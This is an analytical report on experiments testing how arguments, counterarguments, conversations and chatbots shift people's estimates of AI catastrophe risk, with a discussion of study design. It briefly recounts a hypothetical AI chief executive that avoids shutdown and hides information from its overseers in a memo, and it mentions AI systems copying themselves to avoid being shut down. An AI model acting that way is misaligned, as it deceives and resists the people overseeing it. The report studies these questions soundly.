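The first round of the AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments under each argument and left them unanswered. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The sign test here is a new calculation. If the 28 people who moved had each been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7, in either direction, would be

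2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 28. So the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In the main round, after Grace and Young had removed the counterarguments, 57% of participants who changed their answer raised it, compared with 25% when participants had seen counterarguments. Grace and Young now think the counterarguments caused the earlier falls.

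Grace and Young may well be right, but they compared rounds of a poll rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. The rounds had different participants, and the poll variously used a text box, a slider or a set of buttons to collect answers. People's answers moved more in both directions with a slider, on which it is hard to hit the same number twice. About 70% of the people who saw counterarguments changed their answer, against 35% in the main round, so the answer format may have differed too. But a slider would not explain why three quarters of the changes were downward.

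The older studies also predict a smaller rise after unanswered objections, but here p(doom) fell. One possible reason is that the objections came last, so participants gave their second answer with the sceptics' case fresh in their minds.

Participants often lowered their estimate even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling. The poll's wording didn't make clear whether "this argument" included the counterarguments, so some participants may have meant that the objections were compelling.

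One reader called the reversal embarrassing and suggested adding a response to each counterargument, hoping this would cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists and leave the effect of the argument itself. O'Keefe's averages suggest that the responses could slightly more than cancel the effect of seeing a counterargument.

### Is a lower estimate a failure?

The counterarguments made the message fail by the standard of a campaigner who wanted to raise concern. But a participant who lowered their estimate after reading a good objection may have been reasonable to do so.

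Suppose a reader starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The case for AI risk doubles the odds, the objections then divide them by three, and the answers to the objections double them again. (These numbers are invented.) Under Bayes' rule, the three messages leave the reader here:

- one-sided: 2 to 4, or 33%
- objections unanswered: 2 to 12, or 14%
- objections answered: 4 to 12, or 25%

If the answers settle the objections, 25% is the right estimate. The one-sided message leaves the reader's estimate 8 points too high, and the message with unanswered objections leaves it 11 points too low. A campaigner who judged the messages only by how much they raised p(doom) would choose the one-sided message.

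A fall could be reasonable even if the case for AI risk is stronger than the case against it. Participants may have already taken the more familiar dangers into account in their first answer, while the objections were more likely to be new to them.

Participants may instead have lowered their p(doom) because they saw a list of objections, without weighing them. A team could test this by randomly giving readers strong objections, weak ones or none. If weak objections lowered p(doom) as much as strong ones, it would be hard to argue that readers were responding to evidence.

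### Choosing arguments that persuade or arguments that are true

Readers of Gates and Burns' 2022 pilot disagreed about whether anyone should choose arguments by how well they persuade. One defended gentle texts, which let researchers work out the alarming implications themselves. Another found this frightening, because a technique that persuades people whether or not the conclusion is true gives them no reason to trust it. This reader said arguments that work this way should be discarded.

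The first reader replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same approach on people who worry about AI. If everyone did so, the truest arguments should persuade the most people. Drawing people's attention to a topic is also more respectful than pushing them towards a conclusion, because it leaves them free to disagree. A third reader thought it was fine to adjust tone, timing and length as long as the content stayed honest.

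The Army experiment shows why the second reader's worry is serious. Japan surrendered less than four months after the victory in Europe, so both programmes had persuaded soldiers of something false. The material came from official releases and most military experts believed the conclusion, so nobody needed to lie. Researchers who use an experiment to pick the most persuasive of several messages about AI would pick a mistaken one as readily as a correct one.

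Honesty and persuasion conflict less often than this suggests. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that people found messages more persuasive, on average, when the writer spelled out the supporting arguments (a correlation of 0.14), named the sources of information (0.07) or stated the conclusion openly (0.10). Stating the conclusion helped about as much with audiences who opposed it, which is some evidence against easing researchers in with gentle texts.

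Presenting the sceptics' case conflicts with persuading readers mainly when a writer knows of a good objection and has no good answer. For instance, nobody can yet show whether very capable AI systems will tend to have harmful goals. Going by the older studies, admitting this would make the message less persuasive by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A writer could reduce this effect by defending a weaker claim, such as that the danger is likely enough to justify precautions, because uncertainty about AI's goals undermines that claim much less.

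### Readers who bring their own objections

Machine learning researchers will think of many objections whether or not the writer mentions them. Before reading anything, 42% of Field's participants agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Leaving out the last objection would not stop readers who already hold it from thinking of it, and might suggest that the writer had overlooked it.

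If so, mentioning an objection should reduce persuasion less among researchers than among the public, and answering it should increase persuasion more. The results for high school graduates in the Army experiment fit this prediction, but high school graduates in the 1940s are very different from people who publish machine learning research.

A two-sided text also leads people to expect a complete account. Days before the Army broadcasts, the Soviet Union had announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan, but neither programme mentioned possible Soviet help. This omission bothered 23% of those who heard the two-sided programme and 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on Soviet help, 37% thought the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme.

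Hovland and colleagues concluded that a two-sided message may "boomerang" if it omits an important point. Their results support this more for credibility than for persuasion, because the two-sided programme still moved these men slightly more (43% against 36%). But losing credibility with researchers could be harmful. A short text can't answer all their objections, so it would help to ask some researchers beforehand which objections they find most convincing.

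The answers to objections also have to be good, because a weak answer to a good objection could do more harm than saying nothing. Many studies have found that the quality of an argument makes more difference to people who think hard about it. The answer about the off switch at the start of this section might satisfy a casual reader, but a researcher could reply that today's training methods need not produce a system that cares about reaching a goal.

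A team could test whether researchers differ from the public in these ways by randomly assigning people from each audience to read one of four texts: a placebo, a one-sided text, the same text with unanswered objections, or the same text with the objections answered. The one-sided text would need extra supporting detail to match the length of the version with answers. Everyone at the Harvard event heard the counterarguments, so Kestin and Soares could not measure the effect of including them.

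If researchers already have the objections in mind, the version that leaves them unanswered should persuade researchers about as well as the one-sided version, but it should be clearly less persuasive to the public. The version with answers should have a larger advantage among researchers than among the public. The team could also test inoculation by sending everyone the same sceptical article a week later and asking for their p(doom) again.

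## Do conversations persuade better than texts?

Someone writing about AI risk has to guess which objections readers will raise, whereas a speaker can ask. One researcher may think advanced AI is centuries away, and another that people could always switch it off. They need different answers, and if a page covers both, half of it will address an objection the reader doesn't hold.

Suppose five objections are equally common and each researcher holds one of them. A page with room for two answers would address the objections of 40% of its readers. A conversation of the same length could address any researcher's objection, if the speaker had good answers to all five. The speaker can also notice when an answer fails and try another. And because leaving a conversation is ruder than closing a web page, more people will hear the argument to the end.

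But conversations also tend to take longer than reading a text, and a listener may agree out of politeness or to end an awkward conversation. The speaker may also be unusually well informed or likeable. If a researcher changes their mind after an hour with such a person, the cause could be the length of the conversation, the speaker or the format. The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, a short talk followed by a long discussion, did not separate these three factors.

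### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before the reading pilot with Burns, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Few people accepted Gates's invitation. Those who did included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors.

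Gates began with the researchers' own work, the benefits and risks of AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years. The arguments came next, in a fixed order:

1. Investment, better algorithms and better hardware might lead to AI that could replace all human workers. Would this ever happen, and when?
2. Imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. It is hard to translate such wishes into mathematics, so a highly intelligent system might not do quite what its designers intended, which would be dangerous.
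3. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people want a one-page memo before they approve a plan, it could leave out whatever might make them refuse.

The order makes sense because someone who thinks such AI will never exist has little reason to care how it would behave. The order also gave people a chance to reconsider. Of the thirty researchers who said at some point that such AI would never exist, nine also estimated when it might.

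At some point in the interview, 55 people agreed with the second argument and 55 with the third, but agreement was often unstable. At least 18 people called the second argument both valid and invalid, since 58 called it invalid at some point and only 40 never called it valid. They may have changed their minds, or accepted one version of the argument and rejected another.

The common objections to the second argument were:

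- developers will solve such problems in the normal course of building AI
- humans are not well aligned with one another either
- developers will test AI systems and catch faults before release
- nobody will give an AI system an objective that leads to this behaviour
- alignment does not have to be perfect

Researchers who rejected the third argument mostly said that developers would not design the AI's objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

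Most of these objections assume that developers will behave sensibly. An author who knew this could include evidence about developers' actual safety testing, so interviews can help improve texts even if they persuade nobody.

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 40% to 62%.

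That 51% isn't comparable to the result of Field's experiment, in which short excerpts produced no significant change, so the two results don't show that conversations persuade better than texts. Gates had no control group, and AI companies announced striking new systems that spring, such as the image generator DALL-E 2, so researchers who had never spoken to Gates might also have said that their beliefs had changed since the winter. Gates also didn't assign anyone to read the same arguments instead of discussing them, and Field's participants had less than five minutes of reading.

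The 51% also comes from researchers' own answers to a yes-or-no question, asked by the person who had interviewed them. The question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved. Among researchers who had accepted the second argument at some point, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others, as implied by the published figures. That gap could be due to chance, but it shows that a lasting effect need not mean more worry. Some researchers may have understood better why they disagreed.

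A yes-or-no question can also hide more complicated answers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an intellectual opponent had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as complicated. On Gates's question, that last group would have had to choose yes or no.

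### Chatbots against a page of text

The largest experiments that randomly assigned people to a conversation or a written message used chatbots and focused on British politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. In two of the studies, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model.

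Conversation was clearly more persuasive:

| Model | Extra effect of conversation | Implied effect of the text | Implied effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 points (41% more) | about 7 points | about 10 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points (52% more) | about 7 points | about 10.5 points |

The last two columns were calculated for this report from the published differences and percentages. They show that a short text had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Assuming answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the extra effect of conversation is 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, slightly more than the total effect of a typical message in Coppock's experiments.

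The effect of talking with GPT-4o also lasted, with between 36% and 42% of it remaining a month later. About the same share of the effect of Coppock's messages remained after only ten days, although the topics and participants were different.

However, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. The conversations therefore took roughly nine times as long and had about one and a half times the effect. A 2,000-word text would have been a fairer comparison. But participants averaged seven exchanges, even though they could have stopped after two without losing any pay. Conversation may hold people's attention for nine minutes when a long article would not, in which case the extra time is part of its advantage.

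Other results from these studies suggest that answering the listener's own objection matters less than one might think. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave some of the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, but this added only 0.4 points. They also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to draw out people's views before arguing did worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to supply a lot of facts and evidence did best, scoring 2.3 points higher than those given the simple instruction.

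This test is imperfect, because even a model with no advance information could respond to the participant's replies. But if the volume of information explains much of conversation's advantage, a longer and denser page could make up some of the difference.

Neither this study nor its 2026 successor describes AI risk as one of its topics. The first covered 707 political positions in areas such as health care, immigration, taxation and climate change. A few may have touched on AI, but the results are about ordinary policy disputes. Most people have heard both sides of an argument about taxes, but far fewer have discussed whether an AI system would resist being switched off, so a conversation might add more on that subject.

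### How much depends on the speaker

The 2026 study held the format constant and changed the speaker. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, British participants discussed one of ten policy positions in writing with either an AI system or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The conversations lasted 14 minutes at the median. The human persuaders had these effects:

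| Persuader | Effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions, and they had eight hours of paid preparation. Even so, the AI systems beat them comfortably.

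The choice of speaker therefore made a larger difference than the choice between conversation and text had in the earlier study, where conversation beat text by about three points. Here, the AI systems beat ordinary people by more than eight. Across the two studies, the 200-word texts had about the same effect as a conversation with one of the tournament's top performers, and a larger effect than a conversation with a typical online worker. This comparison is rough because the positions and control groups differed, but it suggests that a campaign volunteer may not persuade people better in conversation than a well-written page would.

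The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems limited to human message length and speed. These made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and had no measurable lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

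It is less clear whether a large number of claims would persuade machine learning researchers. In the 2025 study, instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under the others. Participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Researchers hearing about their own field would notice more of the errors, and a single bad error might make them doubt the other claims.

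The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. Gates's follow-up came after a similar interval. If the effects of interviews about AI risk fade as quickly as those of these political conversations with humans, many of the researchers who reported a lasting effect may have been remembering a good discussion more than holding a new belief. But Gates's interviews were three or four times as long and were about the participants' own profession.

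Talking to a machine also changes the social pressure, since there is nobody to offend. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who believed they were debating a human. This is only a correlation, and people may have decided their opponent was an AI because they found it convincing. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, dialogues with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories even when people think they are talking to a human.

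### Forecasters who argued for months

If conversation persuades by finding and answering objections, long discussions between well-informed people should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice held such discussions about AI risk.

The first attempt was a 2022 tournament for 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on particular risks. Participants worked through four stages over four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially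 changed the other's views.

Perhaps the tournament was too large for people to get to the bottom of their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

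| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. These changes may overstate the effect of the discussions, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The organizers had also picked people with extreme views, so some regression to the mean was likely.

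Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant fields. The sceptics, however, assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Answering an objection does little to persuade someone who doubts that this kind of reasoning can predict the future at all.

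One reader of the results pointed out that predicting a break with history requires a more complicated argument than predicting more of the same. Another replied that this was probably true, but that the result should still worry the concerned side. If a long argument fails to move intelligent people with a record of good predictions, this reader argued, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual reasons for distrusting long arguments about the future. Both points are reasonable, but we can't infer from either how a typical machine learning researcher would respond. These participants had firm views and knew that the other side was trying to change them, whereas many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment.

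The sceptics gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory, and one of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Another eight weeks of discussion might go differently after the break-in at Hugging Face, but much of the difference would be due to the incident.

### Letting people find the argument themselves

In a conversation, listeners can also produce part of the argument. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and the idea is that people trust reasons they came up with more than reasons they are given.

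In the early 2010s, Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, a research organisation, spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate philosophy classes, leading the students towards the conclusion that AI is dangerous. He did not ask them to argue for it themselves. He surveyed them before and after the sessions.

In the main exercise, students planned how an AI system could become the best possible chess player. Anders then pointed out weaknesses in their plans. For example, a thunderstorm could cut off the power, so the system would need a backup generator. But people might refuse to install one, so the system would also have to deal with people. By repeatedly asking how the AI would do each thing, he led the students to work out why a machine with a harmless goal might seek resources and control. Afterwards, they expected advanced AI to have a larger and worse impact than they had expected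 before, and the changes were statistically significant.

The exercise is ingenious, but the study can't show that self-persuasion caused the change. It had no control group, and Anders also showed the classes a video of an unsettling robot and ominous clips from *Terminator 2*. He was their teacher, and he had told them beforehand that the arguments about AI were "awesome" or "epic". One reader suggested using the same method to teach other classes that aliens would invade or that the biblical end times were near. If those students became just as worried about aliens, the method would be persuasive whatever the conclusion, and its success would not be evidence for the argument about AI.

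The writing experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues are better evidence because they had a randomly assigned comparison group. But the stories people wrote were about their own lives, so personal relevance may explain why writing changed attitudes more than reading did. A team could isolate self-persuasion by asking some researchers to write the best case for AI risk they can and having other researchers read one of those cases.

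### A fair trial for researchers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned machine learning researchers to discuss AI risk or read about it. In a simple version, experimenters would recruit published researchers, ask for their p(doom), and randomly assign them to half an hour of conversation or reading. The text would contain the same arguments as the speaker's notes, including answers to common objections. Transcripts from the 83 Gates interviewees who agreed to share theirs would help in writing both.

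This would show whether conversation works better, but not why. Readers would see answers to objections they don't hold, while each listener would hear mostly relevant ones. To separate the possible causes, the team could first ask every participant for their main objection to the case for AI risk, and then assign them to one of four groups:

| Group | What they do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Discuss AI risk with a trained speaker |
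| Matched transcript | Read a conversation with someone who had the same main objection |
| Mismatched transcript | Read a conversation with someone who had a different one |
| Placebo conversation | Discuss an unrelated topic in machine learning with the same speaker |

If the matched transcript did better than the mismatched one, answering the right objection would matter. If the conversation did better than the matched transcript, taking part would matter too, either because it holds attention or because it creates social pressure. The placebo conversation would show how much a pleasant half-hour with someone who works on AI safety changes people's views by itself.

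Giving the conversation and reading groups equal time takes some planning. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a half-hour conversation runs to about 4,500 words, which most researchers could read in 20 minutes. The readers could spend the remaining ten minutes writing down their objections, but they might then start to persuade themselves, in either direction. Holding the conversations in writing would make the transcripts more natural to read, but human speakers would then discuss far less in the same time.

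The team should use several speakers and assign them at random, because a trial with one brilliant speaker would mostly measure that person's skill. An AI system could be one of the speakers, with its messages limited to human length in half its conversations. Someone other than the speaker should collect participants' answers anonymously, on the day and again some months later. The analysis should include everyone who was assigned to a group, even those who leave early. Otherwise either format could look more persuasive than it is because sceptics had closed the text or declined to talk.

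## What should be measured, and how large a study must be

Anyone planning a trial like this must also decide what to ask participants afterwards and how many to recruit. These decisions are linked because the changes that matter most to a campaigner usually take the largest samples to detect.

### From liking a text to acting on it

The table lists possible outcomes, starting with the one furthest from action.

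| Outcome | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Whether people would be willing to read or share the text | Whether they believe it |
| Agreement | Whether they accept a particular claim | How likely or how bad they think the danger is |
| Stated probability | How likely they think a catastrophe is | Whether it bothers them |
| Concern | How much the danger bothers them | Which danger they have in mind |
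| Priority | Whether they put AI ahead of other problems | Whether they worry more about AI or less about the rest |
| Policy support | Which rules they would accept | Their reasons, since people can back safety tests without fearing extinction |
| Behaviour | What they will do at some cost in time, money or reputation | What they believe, since people also act for other reasons |

Most tests of AI risk messages have used outcomes from the upper rows. For example, the MaxDiff survey by Trippenbach and colleagues measured only how compelling people found the messages relative to one another. Hoes and Gilardi went further by including a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 outcomes, although their article focuses on beliefs.

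The easiest behaviour to record among machine learning researchers is whether they ask for more to read. Asking takes almost no effort, and a sceptic may want the next paper in order to refute it. Signing a public statement is stronger evidence because colleagues can see it, but a researcher who is privately worried may refuse for the same reason. Applying for a grant takes days of work, though some applicants will mainly want the money. A change of research project is closest to what most campaigners hope for, but it could take a year to show up, and experimenters would have to check publications instead of relying on people's own accounts. Gates relied on such accounts, in which 12 of 82 interviewees reported doing something new in their work.

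Two outcome measures can rank the same messages differently. In the April 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Fox News video raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 8 percentage points, and a *Time* article on uncontrollable AI raised it by about 4. But concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points after the article and by 0.7 after the video. With 50 people per item, luck could explain the reversal. It could also come from a few viewers who gave much higher probabilities after the video, since the median estimate rose much less than the average.

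Measuring behaviour instead of attitudes can also change the size of a difference. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 had a little under twice the effect of professional canvassers on political attitudes, but were more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

### The same question, different answers

In the AI Impacts poll, some participants typed their p(doom) into a text box, some used a slider, and others clicked a button for a range. People who saw buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed.

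The format also affected how often people changed their answers. They did so most often with the slider, and about as often with buttons as with the text box, which surprised Grace. One button covered 5% to 25%, so a participant could go from 6% to 24% without clicking a different one.

To combine the formats, Grace treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range. For 5–25%, that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. The poll's overall median was also 11%, so the choice of conversion rule may have affected even the median.

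Much larger shifts are possible. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes asking members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, but it fell to one in 30 million after they saw eight or ten known probabilities of rare events. When Karger's team removed the lowest of these probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". By contrast, Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while putting the risk at about 15%.

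The lower answers are not necessarily worse. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. This was close to the true figure of about one in 50,000, but she had raised her estimate at least fourteenfold without learning anything about bees.

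Researchers may be less sensitive to such comparisons. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said they expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already formed considered views. Another participant replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a lot.

A single respondent can also distort an average of stated probabilities. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, about 45 people read each text. If one of them had moved from 1% to 90%, the group's average would have risen by 2 points, more than the 1.3-point average rise for the real arguments. Comparing odds on a logarithmic scale reduces this problem, but a change from one in a million to one in 100,000 then counts as much as a change from 10% to 53%. A few sceptics who are careless about how many zeros they write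 could therefore dominate the result. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

Some people may also be unsure what the question means. One reader of the AI Impacts results said that "substantially disempowered" could describe futures that were not especially bad. Another, with a background in the psychology of argument, suggested replacing probabilities with a scale from 0 to 10. Some people who hear that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers still say the odds of picking either are fifty-fifty.

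Hoes and Gilardi's question about AI's capability to cause harm was ambiguous, so in their second study they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. Participants rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked only about impact, they might have concluded that people took both dangers equally seriously.

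Even the people who write a question can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who make monthly forecasts about AI. The institute asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of victory.

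### Pleasing the researcher and running out of room

A demand effect occurs when participants give the answer they think the researchers want. The risk is greatest when researchers ask directly whether a text had an effect. Wilson's pilot asked participants directly whether the material had changed their concern and their policy views, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after an average of three minutes with the material.

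Researchers can test for demand effects by telling a random half of participants that they expect the text to raise concern, and the other half that they expect it to lower concern. If both halves gave similar answers, a wish to please would be an unlikely explanation for the main result. Asking participants for something they wouldn't give lightly, such as time or a public signature, also helps, because few people will give it just to please a stranger.

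A ceiling effect occurs when people start so close to the top of a scale that their scores can hardly rise. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. No talk could have raised that figure by more than 7 points. The share who strongly agreed had more room to grow, and it rose from 73% to 85%.

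The same problem affects questions for researchers. Before reading anything, Field's participants averaged 3.92 out of 5 on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They averaged 3.13 on whether such risks are overstated, which left more room to move in either direction. P(doom) has the opposite problem because a researcher who starts at zero can't go lower, so the question would miss any backlash among the firmest sceptics.

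Coarse answer ranges can exaggerate a change or hide it. With the midpoints that Kestin and Soares used, a move from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% as no change.

### How many people?

The power of a study is its chance of finding an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true effect is *d* standard deviations, each of two equal groups needs about

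2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% target. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 393 people in each group. Among the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 0.2 standard deviations of p(doom) is roughly 5 percentage points.

A question asked before the message reduces the number needed. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, the team needs only 1 − 0.7², or 51%, as many people. The last two columns show how many invitations two groups would require if 10% of those invited took part, as in Field's survey:

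| True effect | People per group | The same, with a "before" question | Invitations | The same, with a "before" question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 33 | 1,260 | 660 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 201 | 7,860 | 4,020 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 | 31,400 | 16,020 |

These figures are optimistic because some people who start a survey do not finish it. In Field's survey, 87 people finished, or 8% of those emailed. At that rate, a study that needs 786 completers would have to send about 9,800 invitations.

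The row for 0.1 may be the most realistic. A typical effect in Coppock's experiments on the public was about that size, and policy professionals changed their views only half as much as the public after reading the same article. Specialists who already disagree may be even harder to persuade, judging by the four-month tournament that Karger and colleagues ran. For the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues sent roughly 18,500 invitations, judging from the response rate. Detecting an effect of 0.1 without a "before" question would take more than that.

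Ranking two arguments takes even more people than showing that one of them works. Suppose one text has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and another has an effect of 0.1. To detect the difference of 0.1 between them, the team would need 1,570 readers for each text, instead of the 393 needed to detect the first text's effect.

Studies that measure behaviour need many participants because most people do nothing. If a text raised the share of researchers who asked for more reading from 5% to 10%, a study would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who applied for a grant would take about 2,300 people in each group.

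### What a null result means

Each of Field's four texts had about 22 readers. The smallest effect that such a study would find 80% of the time is

2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84 standard deviations

or about 0.6 if answers before and after the reading correlate at 0.7. Either would be a huge effect for a short excerpt.

If a text had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, Field had only about a 10% chance of detecting it, or 15% using the "before" answers, so the study would probably have found nothing whether or not the texts worked. Even with the "before" answers, a measured effect of exactly zero would have had a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.4 standard deviations. A result like that is evidence against a large change of mind, but it can't show that researchers resist arguments or that the four texts were equally good.

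A significant result from such a small study would also have been misleading. Without the "before" answers, an effect had to reach about 0.59 standard deviations to count as significant. A text with a true effect of 0.2 could therefore reach significance only if chance made its effect look about three times as large as it was. For this reason, significant results from small studies tend to overstate effects.

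A null result from 786 people would be more informative, because the confidence interval would extend only 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would rule out an effect of 0.2 for the text and outcome tested, among readers like the participants. An estimate of 0.1 would also be statistically insignificant, but its interval, from −0.04 to 0.24, would include 0.2. Researchers should therefore publish the interval and state beforehand what size of effect would be large enough to matter.

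### How long effects last

Most persuasion fades, but studies differ on how quickly. In a preliminary test for Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people discussed social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101. The table compares this with other results:

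| Study | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Coppock's experiments, mostly with short messages | 10 days | A third to a half |
| Velez and colleagues, chat about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), chat with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), chat with an AI system | 5 to 10 months | 15% |
| The same, chat with a human | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

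The 60% figure is very uncertain, since the interval for the later effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed its follow-up, too few to measure decay precisely.

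There is almost no evidence on how long the effects of AI risk messages last. No randomized experiment on these messages appears to have a published later follow-up. Gates followed up with interviewees but had no control group. Field lists the lack of a long-term follow-up as a limitation, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the night of the event. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* did not investigate duration either, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

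Detecting an effect at follow-up takes a much larger sample. If a text has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 40% of it remains after a month, detecting the remaining 0.08 takes about 2,450 people in each group. Some participants will also drop out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts did, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A message can be useful even if its effect on belief fades. A researcher who applies for a grant soon after encountering an argument may be working on the project a year later, even if their p(doom) has returned to its original level. It therefore makes sense to offer participants opportunities to act straight after the message and to ask about their beliefs again later.

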